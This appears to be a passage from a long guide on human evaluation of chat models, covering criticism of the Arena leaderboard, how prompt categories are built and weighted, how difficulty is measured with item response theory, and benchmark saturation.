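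The study's second criticism was that Arena data was shared unequally. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Companies that test more private versions also collect more prompts. The share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

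Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones in the study's later version gives 38.6%, close to Arena's count. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That may well be sensible for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data for improving their models.

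To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
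|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms, which is the paper's best-known number. Arena replied that a fixed test with a model judge is not Arena, and it is right about that, since no person voted on these answers. But ArenaHard's prompts came from Arena, and the two sets of rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. A gain on ArenaHard would probably bring some gain on Arena, though nobody knows how much.

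Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, and the team took this as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because a model could become better at all sorts of conversation without learning any new facts, and MMLU wouldn't measure that improvement.

### What Arena changed

Arena pointed out that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. Under those rules, set out by LMSYS, Arena shares the results privately with the developer. But in the same reply Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not been clear. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores.

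Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet some of the study's five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private results still go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
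| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No such quota |
| Show models in proportion to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments, and a correction in the scoring |
| List every retired model | A public list since June 2025 |

Arena also added a rule of its own: if a developer tested a model privately before release, its score is marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This handles luck well, because a version that won by chance will fall back once new votes arrive. Arena can list a model up to two weeks before its official release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the released model differs, as happened with Llama 4, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

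Arena has become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena launched the service in September 2025 and sells it to AI developers among others, so it now earns money from companies that it ranks. Nothing suggests that paying customers get better scores, and Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data. But it is no longer a neutral academic project, and outsiders have good reason to keep checking its work.

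The public vote continues. New models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the text ranking in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Since June, Arena has also ranked models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file. In July it added a ranking by reward models trained on users' past preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*.

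### Tuning a model to the voters

Fresh prompts are a good defence against memorised answers. A closed test set can lose much of its value if it leaks, but a leak would harm Arena less because most of its prompts are new each month.

Users' own prompts are a much weaker defence against a developer who studies what people usually ask and what they like. If one visitor asks for a polite email about a scuffed wall, another will soon want one about a broken blind. The second prompt may count as new, but a model trained on hundreds of polite complaints, in the tone that voters prefer, will be prepared for it. Arena wrote in June 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh and that models therefore can't "predict and plan for" their evaluation, but this is true only of the prompts' exact wording. A check for overlap could find nothing, because the model's training data doesn't need to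 contain any test prompts.

Arena (2025) publicly released 140,000 conversations, and it also gives developers conversation data when they test unreleased models. Developers can use this data to work out which requests are common, write more like them and train their models towards the answers that win votes.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on who will use the model. Tuning a model to Arena's voters makes it better for users who resemble them. But Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which ruled out most long documents. Arena has ranked models separately on uploaded PDF files since March 2026, but a law firm choosing a model to review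 contracts would still learn more from testing models on 100 of its own contracts than from the main ranking.

Such a private set can also help expose tuning. If a new version gains 50 points on Arena but does no better than the old one on the firm's contracts, the developer has probably improved it for Arena's visitors but not for lawyers.

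## Which categories to include and how to weight them

Someone who tests a model for general use has to decide which kinds of request to include and how much each should count. This is less of a problem for a law firm that tests models on its own contracts, because it already knows what it will use the model for.

One view is that the prompts should mirror what users ask. If a quarter of real requests are for help with writing, a quarter of the prompts should be too. The overall win rate then estimates how often users would prefer the model. The other view is that the set should cover every ability about equally, because a model can be very good or very bad at something few people ask for.

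*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) shows that an overall ranking based on usage can hide a model's strength in one category. The researchers calculated win rates for each category in a collection of users' votes, leaving out ties. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top 5 for data processing and analysis. The researchers used a language model to explain the votes, and its explanation for these wins was precision with structured data. Most users had asked for simpler things, so this strength barely affected the overall ranking. Someone who works mainly with spreadsheets could easily choose the wrong model by relying on that ranking.

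Equal coverage has a different weakness, because each ability's weight depends on how finely the evaluator divides it. Splitting coding into Python, Java and SQL gives it three times the weight of an ability left whole.

### How evaluators build a taxonomy

Some evaluators start from usage logs. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. They removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening, and kept at most 200 prompts per user so that heavy users wouldn't dominate. Contractors sorted the prompts into ten categories. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 set reused most of these categories, but in very different proportions.

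| Category | InstructGPT's prompts | NVIDIA's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 13% |
| Open questions | 12.4% | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 7% |
| Chat | 8.4% | 12% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 8% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | 11% |
| Classification | 3.5% | 15% |
| Other | 3.5% | 3% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% | 11% |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 6% |

OpenAI's customers asked for generated text 13 times as often as for classification, while NVIDIA's set has slightly more classification than generation. NVIDIA's mix is much closer to equal coverage across categories, even though its labels came from a usage log.

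Logs also reflect what people think the current product can do. Customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had to ask contractors to write some before it could train the first InstructGPT model.

Other evaluators start from a list of abilities. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) divided single-turn prompts into nine areas: factual questions, procedural questions, language assistance, writing and content creation, dialogue, code, reasoning, recommendations and brainstorming, and safety. Below are four branches of this taxonomy, with invented prompts.

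| Area | Category | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Entertainment suggestions | Music, songs and artists | Suggest five albums for a long drive |
| Recommendations | Personal and professional development | Job search and career advice | Should I mention my gap year in an interview? |
| Language assistance | Grammar, spelling and vocabulary | Vocabulary and word choice | Is there a kinder word than "stingy"? |
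| Writing and content creation | Summarisation and editing | Style and tone adjustments | Make this complaint sound less angry |

The lowest level keeps prompt writers from producing 50 requests for music. The upper levels are useful for reporting, but they can be too broad. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts calculation, data analysis and programming together under technical help. A report at that level would not have shown Claude's lead in data analysis if Claude's coding results were ordinary.

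The published category list in Schaeffer's study also shows how untidy a large taxonomy can become, with separate entries for "Math", "Mathematical Reasoning" and "Reasoning (math / problem-solving)". The list has five subcategories for playing a persona and one for code, so averaging all subcategories equally would count personas five times as heavily as code.

A third approach is to derive categories from real conversations. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the task in each of 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to upload. This produced 13,783 task types, including duplicates such as "recipe suggestions", "cooking tips" and "cooking advice". The team merged duplicates using word rules and the similarity of one-sentence summaries, then checked the result by hand.

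Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid online workers for *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. They sorted the conversations by meaning into 500 small clusters, then merged these into roughly 50 topics per country. After this grouping, one model drafted names for the topics, a second reviewed the names, and the authors checked them.

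They also sorted the same conversations into OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics. A question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as practical guidance in that list, but the clusters separated them. Health was the largest cluster in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan.

Clustering still requires judgement because someone has to choose the number of clusters, and the boundaries between them are often blurred. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) clustered prompts from seven datasets into seven groups. Only 56% of the prompts fell in a group where their own dataset was the most common. Clusters are probably best used to find kinds of request that a planner has missed, with people writing the final category definitions.

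### Prompts that fit more than one category

One of Schaeffer's examples of language assistance is a request to make "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier. The prompt would fit equally well under style and tone adjustments, in the writing area. Without a rule for such cases, two people will label the same set of prompts differently.

Labels for what the user wants seem especially hard to agree on. Two members of Zhang's team independently labelled 129 prompt datasets. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for the kind of thinking a dataset called for and at least 0.81 for each of the other five labels, such as subject area. Single prompts may be easier or harder to label than whole datasets.

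The simplest rule is to give each prompt one main category. Or an evaluator can split a prompt between two categories, so that the parking request counts as half a prompt in each. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella split conversations this way when the messages were evenly divided between two kinds of intent. A prompt can also count in full in both categories, as long as it counts only once in the overall total.

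Forcing a request into one category can remove part of what it tests. One of the two authors read 400 conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections, and nearly all of them also contained a request. For instance, a Nigerian user had paid a huge sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do. If an evaluator shortened this to a question about consumer rights, the prompt would no longer test whether the model responds well to someone who is upset.

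Long conversations make the problem worse because they change subject. *SHIP* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling conversations while protecting privacy, gives two examples. In one, the user moved from a laboratory technique to legal disclosure to Alexander Hamilton, and the tool found all three topics. In the other, the user covered five subjects, but the tool reported only "programming". If the models only have to answer the last message, the evaluator can avoid this problem by labelling that message and recording the number of earlier turns separately.

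Schaeffer's team had raters judge whole conversations of 3 to 15 turns. People talked to every model about similar topics, but their messages were not identical, so part of the difference between two models could come from how the conversations happened to go.

Language works better as a second label than as another category, since people can ask for code or comfort in any language. But what people ask for varies with the language they use. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 88.6% of conversations in which users wanted a task done were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which users expressed themselves. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared conversations on the same topic. An English-only set would therefore tend to miss some topics as well as some languages, and translating it into Hindi would not add the missing topics.

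Each extra type of label multiplies the number of strata. Ten categories in four languages at three difficulty levels make 120 strata, or 6,000 prompts at 50 per stratum. Meta kept the number down for Llama 3 by treating Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese as abilities alongside coding, but a poor overall score in Hindi then doesn't show whether the model struggles with writing letters or writing code.

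### Researchers' tasks and users' requests

For years, research datasets favoured tasks with answers that a program could score. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues compared ShareGPT with 2,911 English-language datasets. More than two-thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, and most of their text came from Wikipedia and news. In ShareGPT, almost every request was for free-form text, and about 23% of requests were of six kinds that earlier research had neglected or treated very differently (advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation).

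Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of research tasks, FLAN and T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the FLAN version to a baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73.4% of the time, though it had the advantage of training on requests from the same source, but from different customers.

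The gap remains in some areas. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that tests of climate knowledge concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users want structured explanations and broader knowledge they can apply.

An evaluator who wants to mirror usage now has far better data, but still has to decide whose usage to mirror. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 4% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were about programming, while coding made up 35% of use on Claude's website and app in February 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, its coding product, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

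Usage also changes quickly. According to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that making, analysing and finding images and other media was the fastest-growing use and had reached 7.8% of messages, with more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A prompt set copied from a 2023 log would contain almost no media requests.

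Anthropic suggests that such changes happen partly because early adopters concentrate on a few valuable uses, such as coding, while later ones bring a much wider range of tasks. If so, weights based on a new product's first users will go out of date as more people adopt it.

### Which categories add information

Human judgements are expensive, so it would help to know which categories a program could score almost as well. Schaeffer and colleagues investigated this using four versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They compared each version with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn conversations. At least three of the 2,104 participants judged each comparison on a scale from 1 (strong preference for Llama) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5).

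The team averaged these judgements into 55 scores per model, one for each branch of the taxonomy. They also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks (standard tests that a program can score) and calculated how closely each benchmark's results tracked each human score.

In most categories, models that did well on the benchmarks also did well with people. The best predictors included parts of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and several tests of common sense and reading. The exceptions were:

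- **Adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety.** Models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower scores from people. The paper suggests that users may find it easier to lead a more capable model into breaking the rules, or that the safety benchmarks are poor.
- **Language assistance and open questions.** Most benchmarks had no clear relationship with what people preferred. The result for open questions surprised the team, because some of the benchmarks consist of open questions.

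The researchers then fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's human scores. Most of the predictions were close.

These results come from four models in one family, which differed mainly in size. Larger models usually do better at most things, so two abilities can rise together without being closely related, as shoe size and vocabulary do in children. Some benchmarks would also match human scores by chance. Two random rankings of four models agree completely one time in 24, so the 8,800 pairs formed from 160 benchmarks and 55 human scores would include about 370 perfect matches by luck alone. The paper warns against reading too much into the predictions.

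Two leading models from different companies in 2026 don't differ in the orderly way that four sizes of Llama 2 did. The study is therefore a weak reason to drop human judgements of, say, factual questions. It is a better reason to keep them for the exceptions, since a developer who relied on benchmarks could have made the models worse on safety without noticing.

Evaluators can look for informative categories by checking where the order of the models changes in their own results. In the votes that *Who Defines "Best"?* analysed, minimax-m1 won 138 mathematics comparisons and lost 30, a far higher win rate than it had elsewhere, so mathematics deserves its own line when those results are reported. If the models keep coming out in the same order in two categories, the evaluator can move some prompts from one of them to a category where the order differs. Small categories need caution, because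 chance can reorder the models when there are few prompts.

### From category results to one number

Once each stratum has a win rate, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

overall win rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the model's win rate in a stratum, w is that stratum's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons on easy prompts, 50% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. Ties count as half a win for each model, so 50% is parity. The table compares Llama 3's planned mix, which was mostly hard prompts, with the same mix after swapping the easy and hard shares.

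| Difficulty | Win rate | Weight in hard mix | Contribution | Weight in easy mix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.1 | 6 points | 0.6 | 36 points |
| Medium | 50% | 0.3 | 15 points | 0.3 | 15 points |
| Hard | 40% | 0.6 | 24 points | 0.1 | 4 points |
| Overall | | 1.0 | **45%** | 1.0 | **55%** |

As with the net win margins earlier, which model wins depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts. With equal shares of each, the models would tie.

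Category weights can also change which model wins. Suppose model A wins 70% of coding comparisons and 48% of all others. If coding counts for 4%, roughly its share of ChatGPT messages in 2025, A's overall win rate is 0.04 × 70 + 0.96 × 48 = 48.9%. If coding counts for 35%, as in the Claude data, the rate is 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 48 = 55.7%. Both weights reflect real usage, but A loses overall with the first and wins with the second.

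A category's weight doesn't have to match its share of the prompts. An evaluator can collect 100 prompts in every category, to test each one fairly, and then weight the results by usage. This removes much of the conflict between reflecting what users ask and covering a range of abilities, and readers can apply their own weights. But weighting can't make up for a category with no prompts, and if a category with few prompts has a heavy weight, a few judgements can sway the total.

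*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates models' strengths separately for each prompt. It can rank models for any collection of prompts, such as one person's chat history, with each prompt counting equally. A company could do the same with its own prompts.

### When to report a total, and when to fix the weights

A single total score makes sense for a single decision, such as whether to replace the model that all of a product's users get. The weights should then reflect those users. A profile, which gives the result for each category, is more useful to developers deciding what to fix and to buyers who need only some of the abilities.

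If model A wins every category, the weights affect only the size of its lead. If it wins some and loses others, the total depends partly on the evaluator's priorities, so the report should include the score for each category and, ideally, totals under two or more plausible sets of weights.

The evaluator should fix the categories and weights before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that the categories the new model won are the important ones, and that decision can seem reasonable to them. Suppose models A and B are equally good and are compared 100 times in each of ten categories, with no ties. By chance, A will do better in some categories than in others. If A's developer reports only its five best categories, A's reported win rate will average about 54%, although its true win rate is 50%.

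Fixed weights also make results comparable from year to year. If the mix moves towards easy prompts between two tests, a model like A can rise from 45% to 55% without improving. An evaluator who wants to update the weights can report the new model's results under both the old mix and the new one, so that readers can separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask.

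## What makes a prompt difficult, and how to set the levels

Model A's win rate varied between 45% and 55% with the share of hard prompts, so the result depends on who decides which prompts are hard, and how. Evaluators define difficulty in several ways, and the same prompt can get a different level under each. For example, a nervous tenant might spend an hour on the email asking the landlord for the deposit and call it hard. By the rule given earlier, it is medium because it has two or three separate requirements. By the models' failure rate, it is easy because almost any current chat model can write it.

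### Labels from people and from models

The cheapest way to set a prompt's difficulty level is to ask the person who wrote it, or an expert in the subject, how hard it is. This makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how much trouble a model would save people, but it is a poor guide to what is hard for models.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of several tests with right answers. They calculated each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly, then compared this with human measures of difficulty. On ARC, a set of school science questions, expert ratings of easy, medium or hard correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most of the human measures had no correlation with difficulty for models or a negative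 one. One reason is that models can fail at things people find trivial, such as counting.

Even people who build models misjudge which prompts will be difficult for a model. *Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Reka wrote test prompts about images. Reka's best model and GPT-4V solved most of the early prompts easily, so the team had to start looking for harder ones.

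Asking a model to rate the difficulty is faster, but the ratings don't seem much better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on questions from a large reading and writing exam. All of them did poorly at identifying the hard questions, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. According to the paper, more capable models may treat most questions as easy. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), ratings by Llama 3.3 70B separated easier from harder questions by only 0.03 to 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the dataset.

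An evaluator who uses a model's difficulty ratings should at least specify who the difficulty is for. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 for two difficulty scores, one for a typical language model and one for a typical college graduate.

### Counting requirements, failures and disagreements

Two people can count the requirements in a prompt, or the steps needed to answer it, by the same rule and check each other's counts. But the count doesn't measure how hard each requirement is. An apology of under 100 words that mentions the date, the price and the shop is easy to write even though it has four requirements, while a poem with only one requirement, that every line be a palindrome, is hard to write.

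Kordi's results show the same weakness. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, which has harder problems. Length predicted difficulty no better overall. Longer answers went with harder questions on MATH but with easier ones on MMLU-Pro.

The failure rate is a more direct measure of difficulty. The evaluator gives the prompt to some reference models, several times each, and records how often the answer is unacceptable. For prompts with no answer key, a rater must decide what is acceptable, for instance by checking whether the reply meets every stated requirement. This method costs more than labeling, and the result depends on which models the evaluator tries. But it shows whether the prompt leaves models any room to differ, which matters most for a comparison.

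Questions that a model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right need a closer look. For the reward model test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 32 answers to each question from each of four models. They generally dropped a question for a model if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of that model's answers were right. A few right answers to a multiple-choice question may be lucky guesses, and a question that a model nearly always gets right is too easy.

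Disagreement among raters is the least reliable sign that a prompt is difficult. If someone asks for a funny wedding toast, raters may split over the jokes even though any model can write a toast. If every model gets a proof wrong, raters who can follow it will agree that the answers are bad. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that people disagreed more about the examples that were hard for models, but couldn't tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

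### Item response theory

A raw failure rate can mislead if different prompts go to different models. Suppose strong models pass prompt X half the time, and weak models pass prompt Y half the time. The failure rates are equal, but X is harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each prompt together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

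P(model i passes prompt j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of giving an acceptable answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the prompt in place of the opposing model and an acceptable answer counted as a win.

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the prompts' difficulties by fitting them to the recorded results, the same way it estimates strengths for Arena's ranking. For example, if a model with ability 0 passes a prompt 27% of the time, the prompt's difficulty is about 1. The formula then predicts that a model with ability 2 will pass it 73% of the time.

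The table shows what the formula predicts for model A, with ability 1, and model B, with ability 0.

| Prompt | Difficulty | Model A passes | Model B passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| Medium | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Hard | 3 | 12% | 5% | 7 points |

A prompt separates two models best when its difficulty falls between their abilities. A hard prompt that both models usually fail is no more useful for this than an easy one that both usually pass. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) therefore keeps a prompt only if at least one model in its reference group passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. The drawback is that few of the kept prompts may be near the level of a model far stronger or weaker than the group.

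If no model passes a prompt, the method can show only that the prompt is harder than the others. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), this happened for 43 of 500 coding problems, even with 32 models. The paper also tested a two-parameter version, which estimates how sharply each problem separates strong models from weak ones as well as how difficult it is. The order of difficulty hardly changed, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the two versions. One parameter is probably enough for sorting prompts into three levels.

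The difficulties also seem to carry over to new models. Kordi and colleagues divided each test into ten difficulty levels and tried Qwen3 models, which they had left out when calculating difficulty. Accuracy fell as the level rose.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a stronger model is more likely to pass every prompt. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption by adding a term for how well each model suits each question. Vibe-Eval has an example of why that might help. A user sent a photo of themselves sitting on a giant teddy bear and asked what colour their hat was. Reka's largest model and GPT-4V answered black, and Claude 3 Opus did not detect a person. Two much smaller models correctly answered blue. Calculating difficulty separately for each category partly solves this problem, because a model that is good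 at code and bad at Hindi then gets a separate ability score for each.

Chat evaluations don't naturally produce passes and failures, so the evaluator can ask raters for a yes-or-no verdict on each answer or fit the formula to scores between 0 and 1. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) fit it to automatic scores for translations in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*

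### When a compared model decides what is hard

Building a hard set from the prompts that a good model fails is unfair to that model if it is also in the comparison. Suppose models A and B each give acceptable answers to 80 of 100 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 20 prompts that A failed, A scores 0 out of 20 and B scores about 16, although the two are equally good.

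Phang and colleagues measured the effect with 18 language models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the test examples, removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. On one of the tests, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

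So the filter did find hard examples, but nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the team used it as the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the filter. With the strongest filters, all the scores were close together, so a few examples could move a model several places.

The same thing happened to Reka, which chose Vibe-Eval's hard prompts because its largest model, Reka Core, failed them. Core came third of 13 models in human preferences on the normal prompts and seventh on the hard ones. Reka expected this and marked Core's score with a warning. The bias is harder to allow for in other sets. Scale Labs describes VISTA as 758 image prompts, each designed to challenge at least one prominent model. A reader comparing two of those models needs to know which of them each prompt was designed to challenge.

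Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by choosing prompts that models outside the comparison fail. These reference models should also come from different families than the models being compared, because Phang's filter worked on the pretrained model, which several chat models may share. Using several reference models is safer than using one, because the choice of hard prompts then doesn't depend on one model's oddities.

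### WizardLM's hard prompts

The best-known early claim about a small model and difficult prompts comes from *WizardLM* (2023). The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite simple instructions into harder ones over four rounds. A rewrite could add a constraint, ask for more depth, replace a general idea with a specific one, require more reasoning or add data such as a table. Another kind of rewrite produced a new instruction on a rarer subject. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 of the resulting instructions and called the fine-tuned model WizardLM.

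Existing test sets had few hard prompts, so the team collected 218 real instructions from open-source projects, online platforms and forums, covering 29 skills that included coding, maths and writing. They used ChatGPT to rate each instruction's "difficulty and complexity" from 1 to 10, but did not define either word, and the scores came without reasons. They called levels 1–4 easy, 5–7 medium and 8–10 hard. One prompt at level 10 asks for a simple version control system in C++. It is ten words long, and would be easy or medium if difficulty were judged by the number of requirements.

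Ten raters each ranked shuffled answers from ChatGPT and three open models (WizardLM, Alpaca and Vicuna), with ties allowed. They judged the answers on relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy.

| Prompts | WizardLM wins | ChatGPT wins | WizardLM's net win margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 218 | 28.0% | 40.8% | −12.8 points |
| Levels 8 to 10 | 42.9% | 35.0% | +7.9 points |

People preferred ChatGPT overall but WizardLM on the hardest prompts. However, GPT-4, used as a judge, gave WizardLM about 88% of ChatGPT's score on those prompts.

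The paper offers two explanations for the conflict. People like tidy, vivid formatting, and they give extra credit for code or maths that runs and passes, provided the answers are otherwise of similar quality. GPT-4's judgement may be closer to the truth if formatting swayed the raters, but the raters' judgement is closer if they noticed which programs worked.

The gap may also be mostly chance. If all ten levels were equally common, about 65 of the 218 prompts would be at level 8 or above. With one verdict per prompt, the percentages would then correspond to roughly 28 wins and 23 losses, and changing three wins to losses would put ChatGPT ahead. Two equally good models would produce a gap of five or more over half the time. Using ten raters can make each verdict more reliable, but 65 prompts would still be a small sample of the difficult things people ask.

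Using ChatGPT to set the levels could also have put it at a disadvantage in the hard group, if it gave high difficulty scores to prompts it handles badly. This effect may have been small, because models rate difficulty poorly. The hard group may have contained more code than the rest, in which case coding could explain a result attributed to difficulty.

The evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT was better overall in 2023. It doesn't support the claim that WizardLM was better on hard prompts.

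### Vibe-Eval and the short life of hard prompts

Vibe-Eval contains 269 prompts about images, 169 normal and 100 hard. The team wanted the hard prompts to be beyond the leading models, interesting or useful to solve, free of errors and unambiguous. It found avoiding errors and ambiguity especially difficult. When a prompt takes several steps of reasoning, the writer can make a mistake at any step of the reference answer, and some errors remained after two rounds of review.

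Judging the answers was hard too. Many prompts required specialist knowledge, so raters relied on the reference answer, which is little help in deciding how much credit to give a partly correct answer. When Reka's own experts judged the answers, they were so harsh that most models looked almost equally bad, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V clearly stood out.

The hard prompts didn't separate the models more often than the normal ones. With the weakest preferences counted as ties, 76.7% of ordinary raters' comparisons were ties on hard prompts and 71.3% on normal ones. The Rasch formula would predict this when prompts are too difficult for most of the models.

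The team also predicted that its hard prompts would stop being hard. In 2024, more than half of them were too hard for every leading model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best automatic score, 60.4% on the whole set and 53.0% on the hard part. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported 67.2% on the whole set. LLM Stats' *Vibe-Eval* gives that score to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and in mid-2026 still listed it as the highest of only eight models. For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind reported results on other image tests, such as Chartography. People seem to have stopped using Vibe-Eval before anyone showed that models had solved it.

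Models have progressed at different rates on other hard sets. Epoch AI describes EnigmaEval as a set of 1,184 puzzles, likewise divided into normal and hard parts. In mid-2026 the leading models still scored near zero on the hard part, so it couldn't rank them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

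A test is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest it allows. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap caused by chance. If the result is R, then

saturation = e^(−R²)

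A saturation value near 1 means the leading models are too close to separate. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, the team replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 20. The standard error is then 9.5 points. R, the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error, is 4/9.5 = 0.42, and saturation is 0.84, which the team calls high. If the scores were 80% and 60%, saturation would be 0.14.

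Of the 60 tests examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Older tests were somewhat more likely to be saturated, and tests that experts had put together were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Private tests can still become saturated as models improve. The four in the sample were no less saturated than the public ones, but four is too few to settle whether keeping a test private helps.

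Stanford HAI says that tests meant to last for years are now saturated within months. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) considers it an open question whether tests now stop being useful sooner, because nobody has measured this with an agreed definition and dated scores. Evaluators can plan to replace hard prompts without settling this question.

A saturated prompt set, on which every leading model does well, can still help buyers. If it covers what users need, they can choose on price. In a human comparison, a rising share of ties is a useful warning of saturation, but raters should also record whether both answers were good or both were bad, because easy prompts and impossible ones can produce the same number of ties.

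### Choosing prompts that separate the models

Since ties cost as much to collect as wins, some researchers try to avoid them. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, had two models answer every prompt and used the probabilities the models assigned to their own words to estimate how different the answers were. Raters would start with the pairs that differed most and stop when the budget ran out.

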